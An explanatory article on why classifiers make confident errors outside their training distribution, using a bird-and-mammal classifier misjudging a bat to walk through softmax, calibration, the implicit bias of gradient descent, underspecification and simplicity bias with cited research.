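# Inductive bias in classifiers and confident errors outside the training distribution

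## Classifiers, training data and the question of the bat

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Suppose a developer trains one to sort photographs of animals into "bird" and "mammal", using pictures of sparrows, gulls, dogs and cows. It sorts new pictures of those four animals almost without error. Bats are mammals, but they have wings, unlike any mammal in the training pictures. Given a picture of a bat, the classifier must still return one of its two labels, and it can return "bird" with a stated probability of 99%.

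In the example, the label is wrong and the probability does not indicate the error. Machine learning researchers study the wrong label as a problem of generalisation, meaning how well a program handles inputs that differ from its training examples. They study the missing warning as a problem of out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates that term to 2017. Its main example of why detection matters is the self-driving car, which should alert the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training.

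### From scores to probabilities

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations that starts from the pixel values of a picture, and its result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. At the end of the chain comes one raw score for each label, called a logit. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With b for the bird score and m for the mammal score, it reads:

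p(bird) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(m))

Here exp(b) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power b. The probability of "mammal" has exp(m) as the numerator, and with more than two labels the denominator has one term for each. Suppose a picture of a gull gets b = 3 and m = 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the probability of "bird" is 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88, and that of "mammal" is about 0.12. With two labels, only the difference between the scores matters, and the formula for "bird" shortens to 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − m))). This is why "logit" in the two-label case usually means that difference, which is 2 for the gull.

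Training is the search for parameters that give the right labels high probabilities. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right label. For the gull picture, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the same scores had come from a picture of a dog, the loss would have been about 2.13. The training procedure changes the parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the average loss. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared cross-entropy with three other training objectives on one network design. They found cross-entropy the most reliable default both for accuracy and for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

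The loss is an average over the training pictures. None of them shows a bat, so training does not directly reward or penalise any answer about bats.

### The training distribution and what lies outside it

The developer needs to estimate how the classifier will do on pictures outside the training set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the standard practice of fitting the classifier to the training data and then measuring its error on examples held back from training. The held-back examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. In the bird and mammal case, they are more pictures of sparrows, gulls, dogs and cows, so a classifier could score almost perfectly on them and still give any answer for a bat.

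The training distribution is the source of the training examples, described by the probability of each possible pair of picture and label. When developers assume that every later input will also come from this distribution, they are making what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input breaks this assumption because it is of a kind that the training distribution never or hardly ever produces.

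Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of "out-of-distribution" in the earlier literature and proposed their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard set of tests for detection methods. Under their definition, a second source of examples is out-of-distribution if, for any share below 100%, some region of possible inputs and labels contains more than that share of the second source's probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Their example contrasts a car with a collection of animal pictures. Taken literally, the definition also covers pictures of bats, since the developer's source never produced a winged animal with the label "mammal".

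### What confidence measures

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses, which is 0.88 for the gull. Lowering both of the gull's scores by ten, to −7 and −9, leaves the confidence at 0.88, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is still 2. Softmax divides a total of 1 among the available labels and reserves none of it for "neither" or "unfamiliar", so with two labels the confidence cannot fall below 0.5. Confidence is often near 1 on strange inputs, and that depends on how the scores behave far from the training data, not on softmax alone.

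A high confidence can still be informative if it matches the facts on average, and calibration is the name for that match. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. As a formula,

P(the label is right, given that confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Researchers check this by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

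The probability in the formula is an average over a distribution, which for Guo and colleagues is the one the training data came from. Good calibration on familiar animals therefore does little to prevent confident errors about the bat. Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 answers about sparrows, gulls, dogs and cows, all with a confidence of 0.99, and 9,900 are right. It is perfectly calibrated on those animals. If it then labels ten bats "bird" with the same confidence, the share of right answers falls from 99% to 98.9%. Few checks would pick up that change, although the classifier was wrong about every bat.

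### Why a learner needs a bias

A rule based on wings and a rule based on fur can both sort the training pictures of four kinds of animal perfectly, yet classify a bat differently. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one such rule rather than the other. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic definition in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. As Gordon and Desjardins quote it in a 1995 article, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples.

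Mitchell wrote that learners need biases, and a small example shows why. Suppose the training pictures include no bats, ostriches or whales. Each of these three animals could be a bird or a mammal, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them, and all eight agree with every training picture. Four of the eight make the bat a bird and four make it a mammal, so a learner with no preference among them has no basis for either answer. More pictures of sparrows and cows would not help, because all eight ways would still fit.

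The general form of this argument is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible two-label problems. In almost all of those problems the labels follow no pattern, so the theorem does not rule out learning on real problems, where they usually do. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets to well below the size that random labels would need, which is possible only if the labels have structure. They also found that language models prefer simple number sequences to complicated ones, even before any training. A learner that favours simple patterns therefore has an advantage on the data it is likely to encounter. They distinguish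 the theorem, which concerns whole learning problems, from the failure of a trained model on an OOD input. The theorem explains why the bird and mammal classifier must have some bias, but not why that bias fails on the bat.

An inductive bias can be hard, ruling some solutions out, or soft, leaving them possible but preferring others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that soft biases are better and gives the example of a curve-fitting method that allows very complicated curves but penalizes each added complication. If the data points lie on a straight line, the method picks the line, even though many complicated curves would also pass through all of them. It can still fit a curve if later data require one.

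The same observations can support opposite predictions under different biases. Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* (2007) gives the example of an urn of ten balls, from which someone draws three, all red. If the urn started with five red and five white balls, two of the remaining seven are red, so the chance of drawing red falls from 1/2 to 2/7. If each ball was instead made red with the same unknown probability, and every value of that probability was equally likely at the outset, the chance rises from 1/2 to 4/5. The three draws don't establish which assumption is correct.

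Yudkowsky also distinguishes inductive bias from statistical bias, which is a systematic direction in a method's errors and always a disadvantage. Whether an inductive bias helps or hinders depends on how well it fits the world, and the same bias can help in one range of inputs and hinder in another. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes a person who logs their energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The result is decent between the points, but beyond them the line keeps falling forever, while actual energy goes up and down each day. Even with more data, this method can never follow a repeating pattern beyond the range of its measurements. The bird and mammal classifier may similarly have a bias that suits the four animals in its training data but happens not to suit the bat.

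### Unseen subgroups and unseen classes

The bat is an OOD input, but one of the available labels, "mammal", is correct, and a better classifier would choose it. Such an input belongs to an unseen subgroup, meaning a kind that is missing from the training data but still fits one of the labels. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) presents a set of tests for this situation. For instance, a model trained only on Poodles and Terriers as its examples of dogs is tested on whether it recognises Dalmatians as dogs. Training and testing use the same labels but different kinds of animal.

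An aeroplane poses a different problem for a classifier trained on cats and dogs. It belongs to an unseen class, so neither label is correct, and the classifier should decline to answer. Improving how it chooses between the two labels cannot help. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and point out that the classifier may still answer confidently if the aeroplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs.

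Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the labels keep their meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The arrival of bats is also a covariate shift, though a change of animal is deeper than a change of light. Semantic shift introduces new classes, and many authors reserve the label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for it alone. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detection method, follows this convention and counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, on the ground that the classifier should be able to handle them. Under that usage the bat would not be OOD, which matters when reading a detector's test results.

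Those results usually distinguish near OOD from far OOD. Near-OOD inputs belong to new classes but resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs look quite different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object such as birds and trucks, the OpenOOD tests use photographs of other objects as near OOD, and handwritten digits or surface textures as far OOD. A detector scores how strange each input is, and the system refuses inputs that score above a threshold. The common measure of a detector's quality, AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

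The bat and the aeroplane therefore need different remedies. A detector that flags the bat prevents a wrong answer, but it also stops the classifier from giving the available right answer, "mammal". To get that answer, the developer has to change the classifier's rule by using different training data or features. This would not help with the aeroplane, where the classifier needs a way to refuse to answer. Flagging foreign inputs can also conflict with classifying unusual examples correctly. Zhang and colleagues observe that a blurry picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, yet many detectors tend to flag such pictures as foreign. In some settings a developer may accept losing those answers. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where a cautious system might answer only on inputs that closely match its training data and pass everything else to a person.

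## How training settles on a rule: the bat worked through

A classifier with only two inputs can make the same mistake about the bat, and its arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Instead of a picture, it receives two features, which are properties of the input that it can use to choose an answer. These are whether the animal flies and whether it has feathers or fur. In the training data, sparrows and gulls fly and have feathers, while dogs and cows don't fly and have fur. These animals cover only two of the four possible combinations. The missing two are flight with fur, as in the bat, and feathers without flight, as in a penguin.

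### The rules that fit

A rule for this classifier is a choice of label for each of the four combinations, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. Training settles the label for two combinations and leaves the other two free. Four of the 16 rules therefore fit the training animals perfectly:

| Rule | Bat | Penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Bird if it flies | bird | mammal |
| Bird if it has feathers | mammal | bird |
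| Bird if it flies or has feathers | bird | bird |
| Bird if it flies and has feathers | mammal | mammal |

Two of the four rules classify the bat as a bird. Only the feather rule classifies both animals correctly, and nothing in the training data favours it.

Far more rules fit a real dataset. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Zoo* (1990), donated by Richard Forsyth, lists 101 animals with 16 features each. Fifteen of the features are yes/no properties such as hair, milk and flight, and the last is the number of legs, which takes six values. That allows 196,608 combinations. The file has 20 birds and 41 mammals, so a classifier that separates birds from mammals can learn the labels of at most 61 combinations from it and has to label the rest some other way.

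The 41 mammals in the file include a fruit bat and a vampire bat, which are useful for showing how the choice of features affects classification. Suppose a developer leaves both bats out of training and trains one learner only on hair and milk. A bat has both, like the antelope and the bear, so this learner classifies it as a mammal. A second learner is trained only on flight, the number of legs, and whether the animal is at least as big as a cat. A bat flies, has two legs and is smaller than a cat. In the rows of the file that Crowe (2022) printed in *Zoo Animal Classification*, 13 of the 20 birds, including the sparrow, crow and gull, have the same three values. No mammal in training flies, so the second learner classifies the bat as a bird.

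The second learner would still classify bats as birds even if both bats were in its training set, labelled as mammals. The set would then include 13 birds and two mammals with identical features, and the probability of "bird" that minimises the loss on those 15 animals would be 13/15, or 87%. The developer's choice of features is a hard inductive bias because it rules out every rule that separates bats from small flying birds.

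To each of these learners, the bat looks like an ordinary training animal, a mammal to the first and a bird to the second. A learner given both flight and coat as features is a harder case, because the two features point to different labels for the bat. The label it chooses depends on how training divides the weight between them.

### The arithmetic of the bat

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier that uses the probability formula for two labels. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products to get the logit. The features must be numbers, so let flight be 3 for animals that fly and −3 for those that don't, and let the coat be 1 for feathers and −1 for fur. Every bird in training is then (3, 1), every mammal in training is (−3, −1), and the bat is (3, −1). The sizes 3 and 1 are arbitrary, but they determine which label the bat gets.

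Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights at each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Write y = 1 for a bird and y = −1 for a mammal, and let p be the probability that the classifier currently gives the right label. The cross-entropy loss on an animal with features (x₁, x₂) then pulls the weights by

(1 − p) · y · (x₁, x₂).

For a bird, y · (x₁, x₂) is (3, 1). For a mammal, it is −1 times (−3, −1), which is also (3, 1). Every training animal therefore moves the weights in the same direction, so weights that start at zero always have the form c(3, 1), where c grows as training continues.

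Before the first step, both weights are zero, so p is 0.5 for every animal. If the developer averages the pull over all animals and multiplies it by a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, 1) = (0.15, 0.05). A sparrow now has the logit 3 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the classifier assigns it a 62% probability of being a bird. The bat has the logit 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4, which already gives it a 60% probability.

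In general a bird's logit is 9c + c = 10c, and the bat's is 9c − c = 8c. Both grow with c, and the bat's always stays at four fifths of the bird's:

| Steps of training, about | c | Probability of "bird" for a sparrow | Probability of "bird" for the bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 90% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 99% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 99.99% | 99.94% |

Longer training makes the classifier more confident in its error. Between the first row and the last, the probability it gives to "mammal", the right answer, falls from about 1 in 7 to about 1 in 1,600, even though the training data contains no bats. The weights that make it more confident about sparrows and cows also make it more confident in its wrong answer for the bat.

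The classifier makes the opposite error on the penguin. At (−3, 1) the penguin's logit is −9c + c = −8c, so when the classifier gives sparrows a 99.9% probability of being birds, it gives the penguin a 99.6% probability of being a mammal. A weighted sum of these two features always gives the bat and the penguin opposite logits, so it can express only the first two rules in the earlier table. Adding a constant would make the other two possible, but with equal numbers of birds and mammals in training, their effects on the constant cancel exactly and it stays at zero.

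The size of a feature counts twice in this calculation. A feature three times as large pulls its weight three times as hard, and the larger weight then multiplies the larger feature. If flight has size a and the coat has size b, the weights are c(a, b), a bird's logit is c(a² + b²) and the bat's is c(a² − b²). The ratio of the bat's logit to the bird's is therefore

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

With a = 3 and b = 1, the ratio is 8/10. Swapping the sizes makes it −8/10, and the classifier correctly labels the bat a mammal with 99.6% confidence. If the sizes are equal, the ratio is zero and the bat stays at 50% however long training continues. A small difference in size has little effect in practice. With a = 1.1 and b = 1, the ratio is about 0.095, and the bat is at only 66% when sparrows reach 99.9%. The bat's probability would still approach 100% eventually, but reaching 99% would take on the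 order of 10²¹ steps.

So the answer for the bat can depend even on the units in which the developer recorded the features. Many developers rescale every feature to the same spread before training, which in this example would give the appropriate answer of 50%. There is no equally simple fix for a neural network, because it computes its own features from the pixels, and some of them are larger or appear earlier in training than others.

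### The theorem behind the example

The direction (3, 1) follows from a general result. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied data that some weighted sum of the features can classify without error, which mathematicians call linearly separable. On such data no finite weights minimise the cross-entropy loss, since larger weights always bring the probabilities a little closer to 1. The weights grow forever, and Soudry and colleagues proved that from any starting point, with any small enough step size, they grow as

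w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t).

Here t is the number of steps and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the shortest set of weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. In the bat example ŵ is (0.3, 0.1), because 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1 and no shorter pair of weights gives a score of 1. After 1,000 steps ln t is 6.9, so the formula gives weights of about (2.07, 0.69), which is the 0.69 × (3, 1) in the table.

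ŵ describes the boundary with the widest margin, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The bat classifier's margin is 3.16. A boundary based on feathers alone also separates the training animals, but its margin is only 1. Intuitively, the theorem holds because an example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as exp(−score) once the classifier gets the training examples right. The examples with the lowest scores, which are the ones nearest the boundary, soon supply nearly all of the pull, and the weights end up as a sum of them.

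A wide margin usually helps a classifier generalise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, notes that only some of the directions that fit the training data generalise well, and uses the theorem with standard margin bounds to explain why gradient descent tends to find good ones. Those bounds apply to new examples from the training distribution, and the bat comes from outside it. The same bias that helps on new sparrows and cows wrongly places the bat 2.5 units inside the bird side of the widest-margin boundary, nearly as deep as the sparrows.

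The theorem also explains the hardening. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the gap between the weights' direction and its limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, which is far slower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as a phase in which the weights mostly get longer while their direction slowly turns. Longer weights produce larger logits everywhere, including on inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Soudry and colleagues proved that if the widest-margin rule misclassifies even one example in a validation set (data held back to monitor training), the loss on that set eventually grows without limit. The loss on the bat rises from 5.5 to 7.4 between the last two rows of the table.

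Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a convolutional network, a common design for images, which they trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, its error on validation pictures fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its average loss on them more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the remaining mistakes, though fewer, added much more to it. They advise developers to use the error rate rather than the loss to decide how long to train. This is sound if only the labels matter, but a user who relies on the probabilities as a warning would be worse off with the longer training, at least on the pictures the network still gets wrong.

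It is less clear how far the theorem applies to deep networks. It covers problems with more than two labels, and it applies to a deep network if training changes only one layer and some further conditions hold. *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods in machine learning, reports that Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to a broad family of deep networks and saw margins keep growing during training on small image datasets. Soudry and colleagues caution that there is no known general way to translate a bias towards short weights into a bias towards particular predictions, and that a deep network can have many equivalent widest-margin solutions. The theorem therefore fully explains the two-feature bat but only partly explains why a network would rely on wings in a photograph.

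### Other learners, same animals

Other training procedures reach different weights from the same data. On a small artificial dataset, Soudry and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam, a popular method that adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Both classified every training point correctly, but Adam did not reach the widest-margin boundary.

Adam's adjustment cancels the threefold difference in pull, so the two weights grow equally from zero. A bird's logit is then four times their shared value and the bat's is twice that value, so when sparrows reach 99.9%, the bat is at 96.9%. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the strongest pull at each step, would never change the coat weight, so the bat would reach 99.9% just as a sparrow does. All of these procedures give the bat the wrong label, but with noticeably different confidence.

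A nearest-neighbour rule has no weights. It stores the training animals and gives a new animal the label of the closest one. The bat at (3, −1) is 2 units from the birds and 6 units from the mammals, so the rule labels it a bird. In general the two distances are 2b and 2a, so the rule follows the larger feature, as logistic regression does, and ties when the sizes are equal. If confidence is measured as the share of nearby animals with the winning label, it is 100% for the bat.

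Decision trees behave differently because they use a series of yes/no tests, and the size of a feature doesn't affect the results. For the four training animals, "does it fly?" and "does it have feathers?" both separate birds from mammals perfectly, so one test is enough. The software has to break the tie arbitrarily, perhaps by taking the feature that comes first in the file. A tree that tests for flight labels the bat a bird, and one that tests for feathers labels it a mammal. Either tree would report 100% confidence, because a tree's confidence is usually the share of training examples in the final group that have the predicted label.

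Trees trained on the full Zoo file, with the bats included, classify the bats correctly, but they use different features to do it. In *Classification*, an online chapter that accompanies a data mining textbook, the tree splits first on milk, which isolates all 41 mammals, and then on feathers, which isolates all 20 birds. UMBC's *Decision Trees in AIMA, WEKA, and SCIKIT-LEARN*, a set of lecture slides, shows a tree that splits first on the number of legs and then uses hair to separate two-legged mammals from birds. Neither tree tests whether a mammal flies.

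Both sources also include an invented or added animal that shows that the choice of rule is partly arbitrary. *Classification* describes a lion with feathered wings that gives milk and can fly. Its tree classifies the lion as a mammal because it tests for milk first. A tree that tested for feathers first would sort the real birds and mammals equally well but classify the winged lion as a bird.

Every fish in the Zoo file lays eggs, and the legless mammals with fins, such as the dolphin, do not, so the UMBC tree used eggs to separate the two groups. In the slides, the lecturer then entered a shark that bears live young, as some real sharks do, and the tree classified it as a mammal. Milk would have separated the training animals just as well and classified the shark correctly. After the lecturer added the shark to the training data, the new tree used milk instead of eggs.

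### Identical training, different models

So far each procedure has given one answer, apart from ties. Starting weights can also vary the answer, because developers normally start neural networks from small random weights instead of zero. Suppose the bat classifier starts at (−1, 3). For a sparrow, −1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 0, so the starting weights contribute nothing to its logit, or to a cow's. Gradient descent changes the weights only along the direction (3, 1), so it never removes this starting component. A sparrow's logit is still 10c, but the bat's is now 8c − 6.

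When sparrows reach 99.9%, this second classifier gives the bat a 38% probability of being a bird and therefore labels it "mammal". The classifier that started from zero gives 99.6%. The two give identical probabilities for every sparrow, gull, dog and cow, so no test on those animals could distinguish them. The theorem still holds, since 8c eventually exceeds 6. By the time sparrows reach 99.99%, the second classifier gives the bat an 80% probability of being a bird and labels it "bird". But a developer who stopped training earlier would have a classifier whose label for bats depended on where it started.

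*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens in practice. In the paper's terms, a training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently on other data, the developer can't use the usual test to choose among them.

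One of their introductory examples is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine this rate but not β or D separately. Pairs of values that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D. The bat classifier, with weights w₁ and w₂, has the same structure. The training animals determine only 3w₁ + w₂, but the answer for the bat depends on 3w₁ − w₂.

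D'Amour and colleagues could not write down the set of equally good models for real systems, so they sampled from it. They trained the same model several times, changing mainly the random seed, which fixes random choices such as the starting weights. They checked that the models scored about the same on ordinary held-out data, then gave them stress tests, which are sets of inputs that probe a specific kind of behaviour outside the usual test. Models that fail a stress test equally may share a flaw, but if their scores vary widely, training has not determined that behaviour.

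The image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They performed almost identically on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

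The copies also disagreed more about individual pictures. Two copies gave different labels to about 25% of ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, and to about 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. Larger models with far more training data disagreed less often, but their rate still rose from 9% to 25%.

An experiment with language models is closer to the choice between flight and feathers. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from different seeds, then trained each copy 20 more times, with new seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. In the stress test, each model rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking",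 and did the same for other professions. The researchers then compared the difference between the two ratings with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. All the models could use gender as a shortcut feature, which predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, and the seed strongly affected how much a model used it.

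The seed can affect confidence too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on images from a camera type not used in training. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that checked these two models only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to trust one model's probabilities more than the other's.

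D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these failures from cases where a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, so removing it lowers that accuracy. Underspecification requires no such loss, because a better rule also fits the training data. The feather rule, for instance, is as accurate on the four training animals as the flight rule. In a preliminary test on a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, the researchers removed the time of day from the inputs and found no loss of accuracy on ordinary data. Developers still need information from outside the training data to know which feature to remove.

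The seed explains only a small part of the failure in these experiments. Average accuracy fell by 56 points between the ordinary and the pixelated photographs, far more than it differed among the 50 copies, so most of the failure was common to all of them. The bat classifier can also fail in the same way across different starts. If it starts at (−0.1, 0.3), a tenth of the earlier starting weights, it calls the bat a bird with 99.3% confidence by the time its confidence on sparrows reaches 99.9%. A developer could train it from a hundred such small random starts and get the same wrong answer every time, even though a rule that gives the right answer would also fit the training data.

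## Which features neural networks prefer

Flight and feathers always go together in the four training animals, but a bat flies without feathers. Experimenters separate features deliberately to find out which ones a network prefers. In a conflict test, they train a network on data in which two features predict the label equally well, then show it inputs in which the features predict different labels. In a removal test, they scramble or erase one feature in the test inputs and measure how much accuracy falls. The two tests can give different results for the same network, which accounts for much of the dispute over texture and shape.

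### Simple features and complex ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that are simple to compute, even when other features predict equally well. To test for it, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes with that feature alone. One piece is enough if every positive example has a value above 0.1 and every negative example a value below −0.1, but the boundary needs four if the values fall into five bands that alternate between the two classes.

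One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 features, a simple one with a single cut-off and 49 complex ones with five bands each. Any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once left the accuracy unchanged and the logits essentially the same. When the simple feature was removed from the training data, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so those features were not too hard to learn.

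Another version of the experiment used pictures that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four image networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect on the networks' answers, although one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

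This preference affects confidence as well as accuracy. Shah and colleagues argue that a network should be confident only when all the predictive features agree. Their networks gave an image of a zero joined to a truck about the same logit as a zero joined to a car, so the contradiction between digit and vehicle did not lower the networks' confidence.

The networks also relied on the simple feature when it was less predictive than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes scored 94% to 95% on test data, and searching over training settings did not improve their accuracy.

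These results don't follow from the widest-margin theorem for linear classifiers. A boundary that used all 50 features would have a much wider margin than one that used only the simple feature, yet the networks did not find it. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer (one layer of computed values between input and output). They showed that when the data contain one simple feature, one three-band feature and otherwise only noise, the weights on the simple feature soon become much larger than the rest. The proof covers a fixed number of training steps, so it doesn't establish what very long training would do.

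Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the most extreme evidence comes from partly artificial data, such as the digit-and-photograph pictures. Researchers use such data because they have no general and rigorous definition of a feature. In an ordinary photograph of a gull, for example, an experimenter can't shuffle the wings separately from the feathers. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results are relevant more widely.

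### Easy to extract, or reliable

A feature may have an advantage before training starts. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made 100,000 pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They passed pictures through networks with random weights and tested how well a linear classifier could recover each feature from the networks' internal values. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

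They then trained networks on data in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. The order was the same in the trained networks, which represented colour more strongly than shape and shape more strongly than texture. In AlexNet, an early image network, training sometimes made the less strongly represented feature harder to recover than it was at the start, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly.

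Hermann and Lampinen also set an easy feature against a more reliable one, using strings of zeros and ones instead of pictures. A weighted sum of the inputs could compute the easy feature. The hard feature was an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, and no weighted sum can compute it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network preferred the easy feature even when the easy feature matched only 80% of the time.

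Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, named the two influences predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated data from a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so at most 90% of the time. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a larger number. They counted a network as biased only if it relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier for the same data did.

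When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied too much on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and right 85% of the time, adding layers to the network increased the bias toward the shortcut.

Hermann and colleagues derived a condition for this trade-off in a very wide network with one hidden layer, using several approximations. Let a be the size of a feature and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, measured before the feature is scaled and in units of the spread within a class. Feature 1 then has more influence on the network than feature 2 if

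a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has μ = 0.84. By this formula, the less reliable feature has more influence once it is about 1.5 times as large as the other.

Networks without a nonlinear step between their layers showed little of this bias. The two-feature bat classifier was also linear, but its answer depended on the size of each feature because its two classes don't overlap. Many sets of weights therefore fit the data perfectly, and the sizes of the features influence which one training finds. In Hermann and colleagues' data the classes do overlap, so a single set of weights has the lowest loss, and enlarging a feature shrinks its weight without changing any answers.

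Image classifiers can prefer a feature because it takes up more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network preferred the circle's colour even if the square's colour was more reliable. The background of an animal photograph often covers more of the picture than the animal, which may help explain why backgrounds so easily become shortcuts.

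Availability and predictivity are harder to separate in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. A feature can therefore appear easy to extract partly because it predicts well.

### Rules and resemblance

A network's preferred feature does not fully determine how it will classify a new combination of features. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) borrowed a second distinction from psychology, between rule-based and exemplar-based learners. A rule-based learner finds the fewest features that explain the labels and ignores the rest. An exemplar-based learner compares a new input with stored examples on all their features, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

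Their method uses three training sets and one kind of test input. They illustrate it with coloured shapes, but it carries over to animals if the test input is a bat:

- **Cue conflict.** The training animals are cows and sparrows. Flight and coat agree, so the answer for the bat reveals which feature the learner prefers.
- **Zero shot.** The training animals are cows and penguins. None of them flies, so both kinds of learner can use the coat and classify the bat as a mammal.
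- **Partial exposure.** The training animals are cows, penguins and sparrows. Some birds fly and others don't, so flight can't be what makes an animal a bird. A rule-based learner uses the coat and answers "mammal". An exemplar-based learner is undecided, because the bat shares its fur with the cows and its flight with the sparrows.

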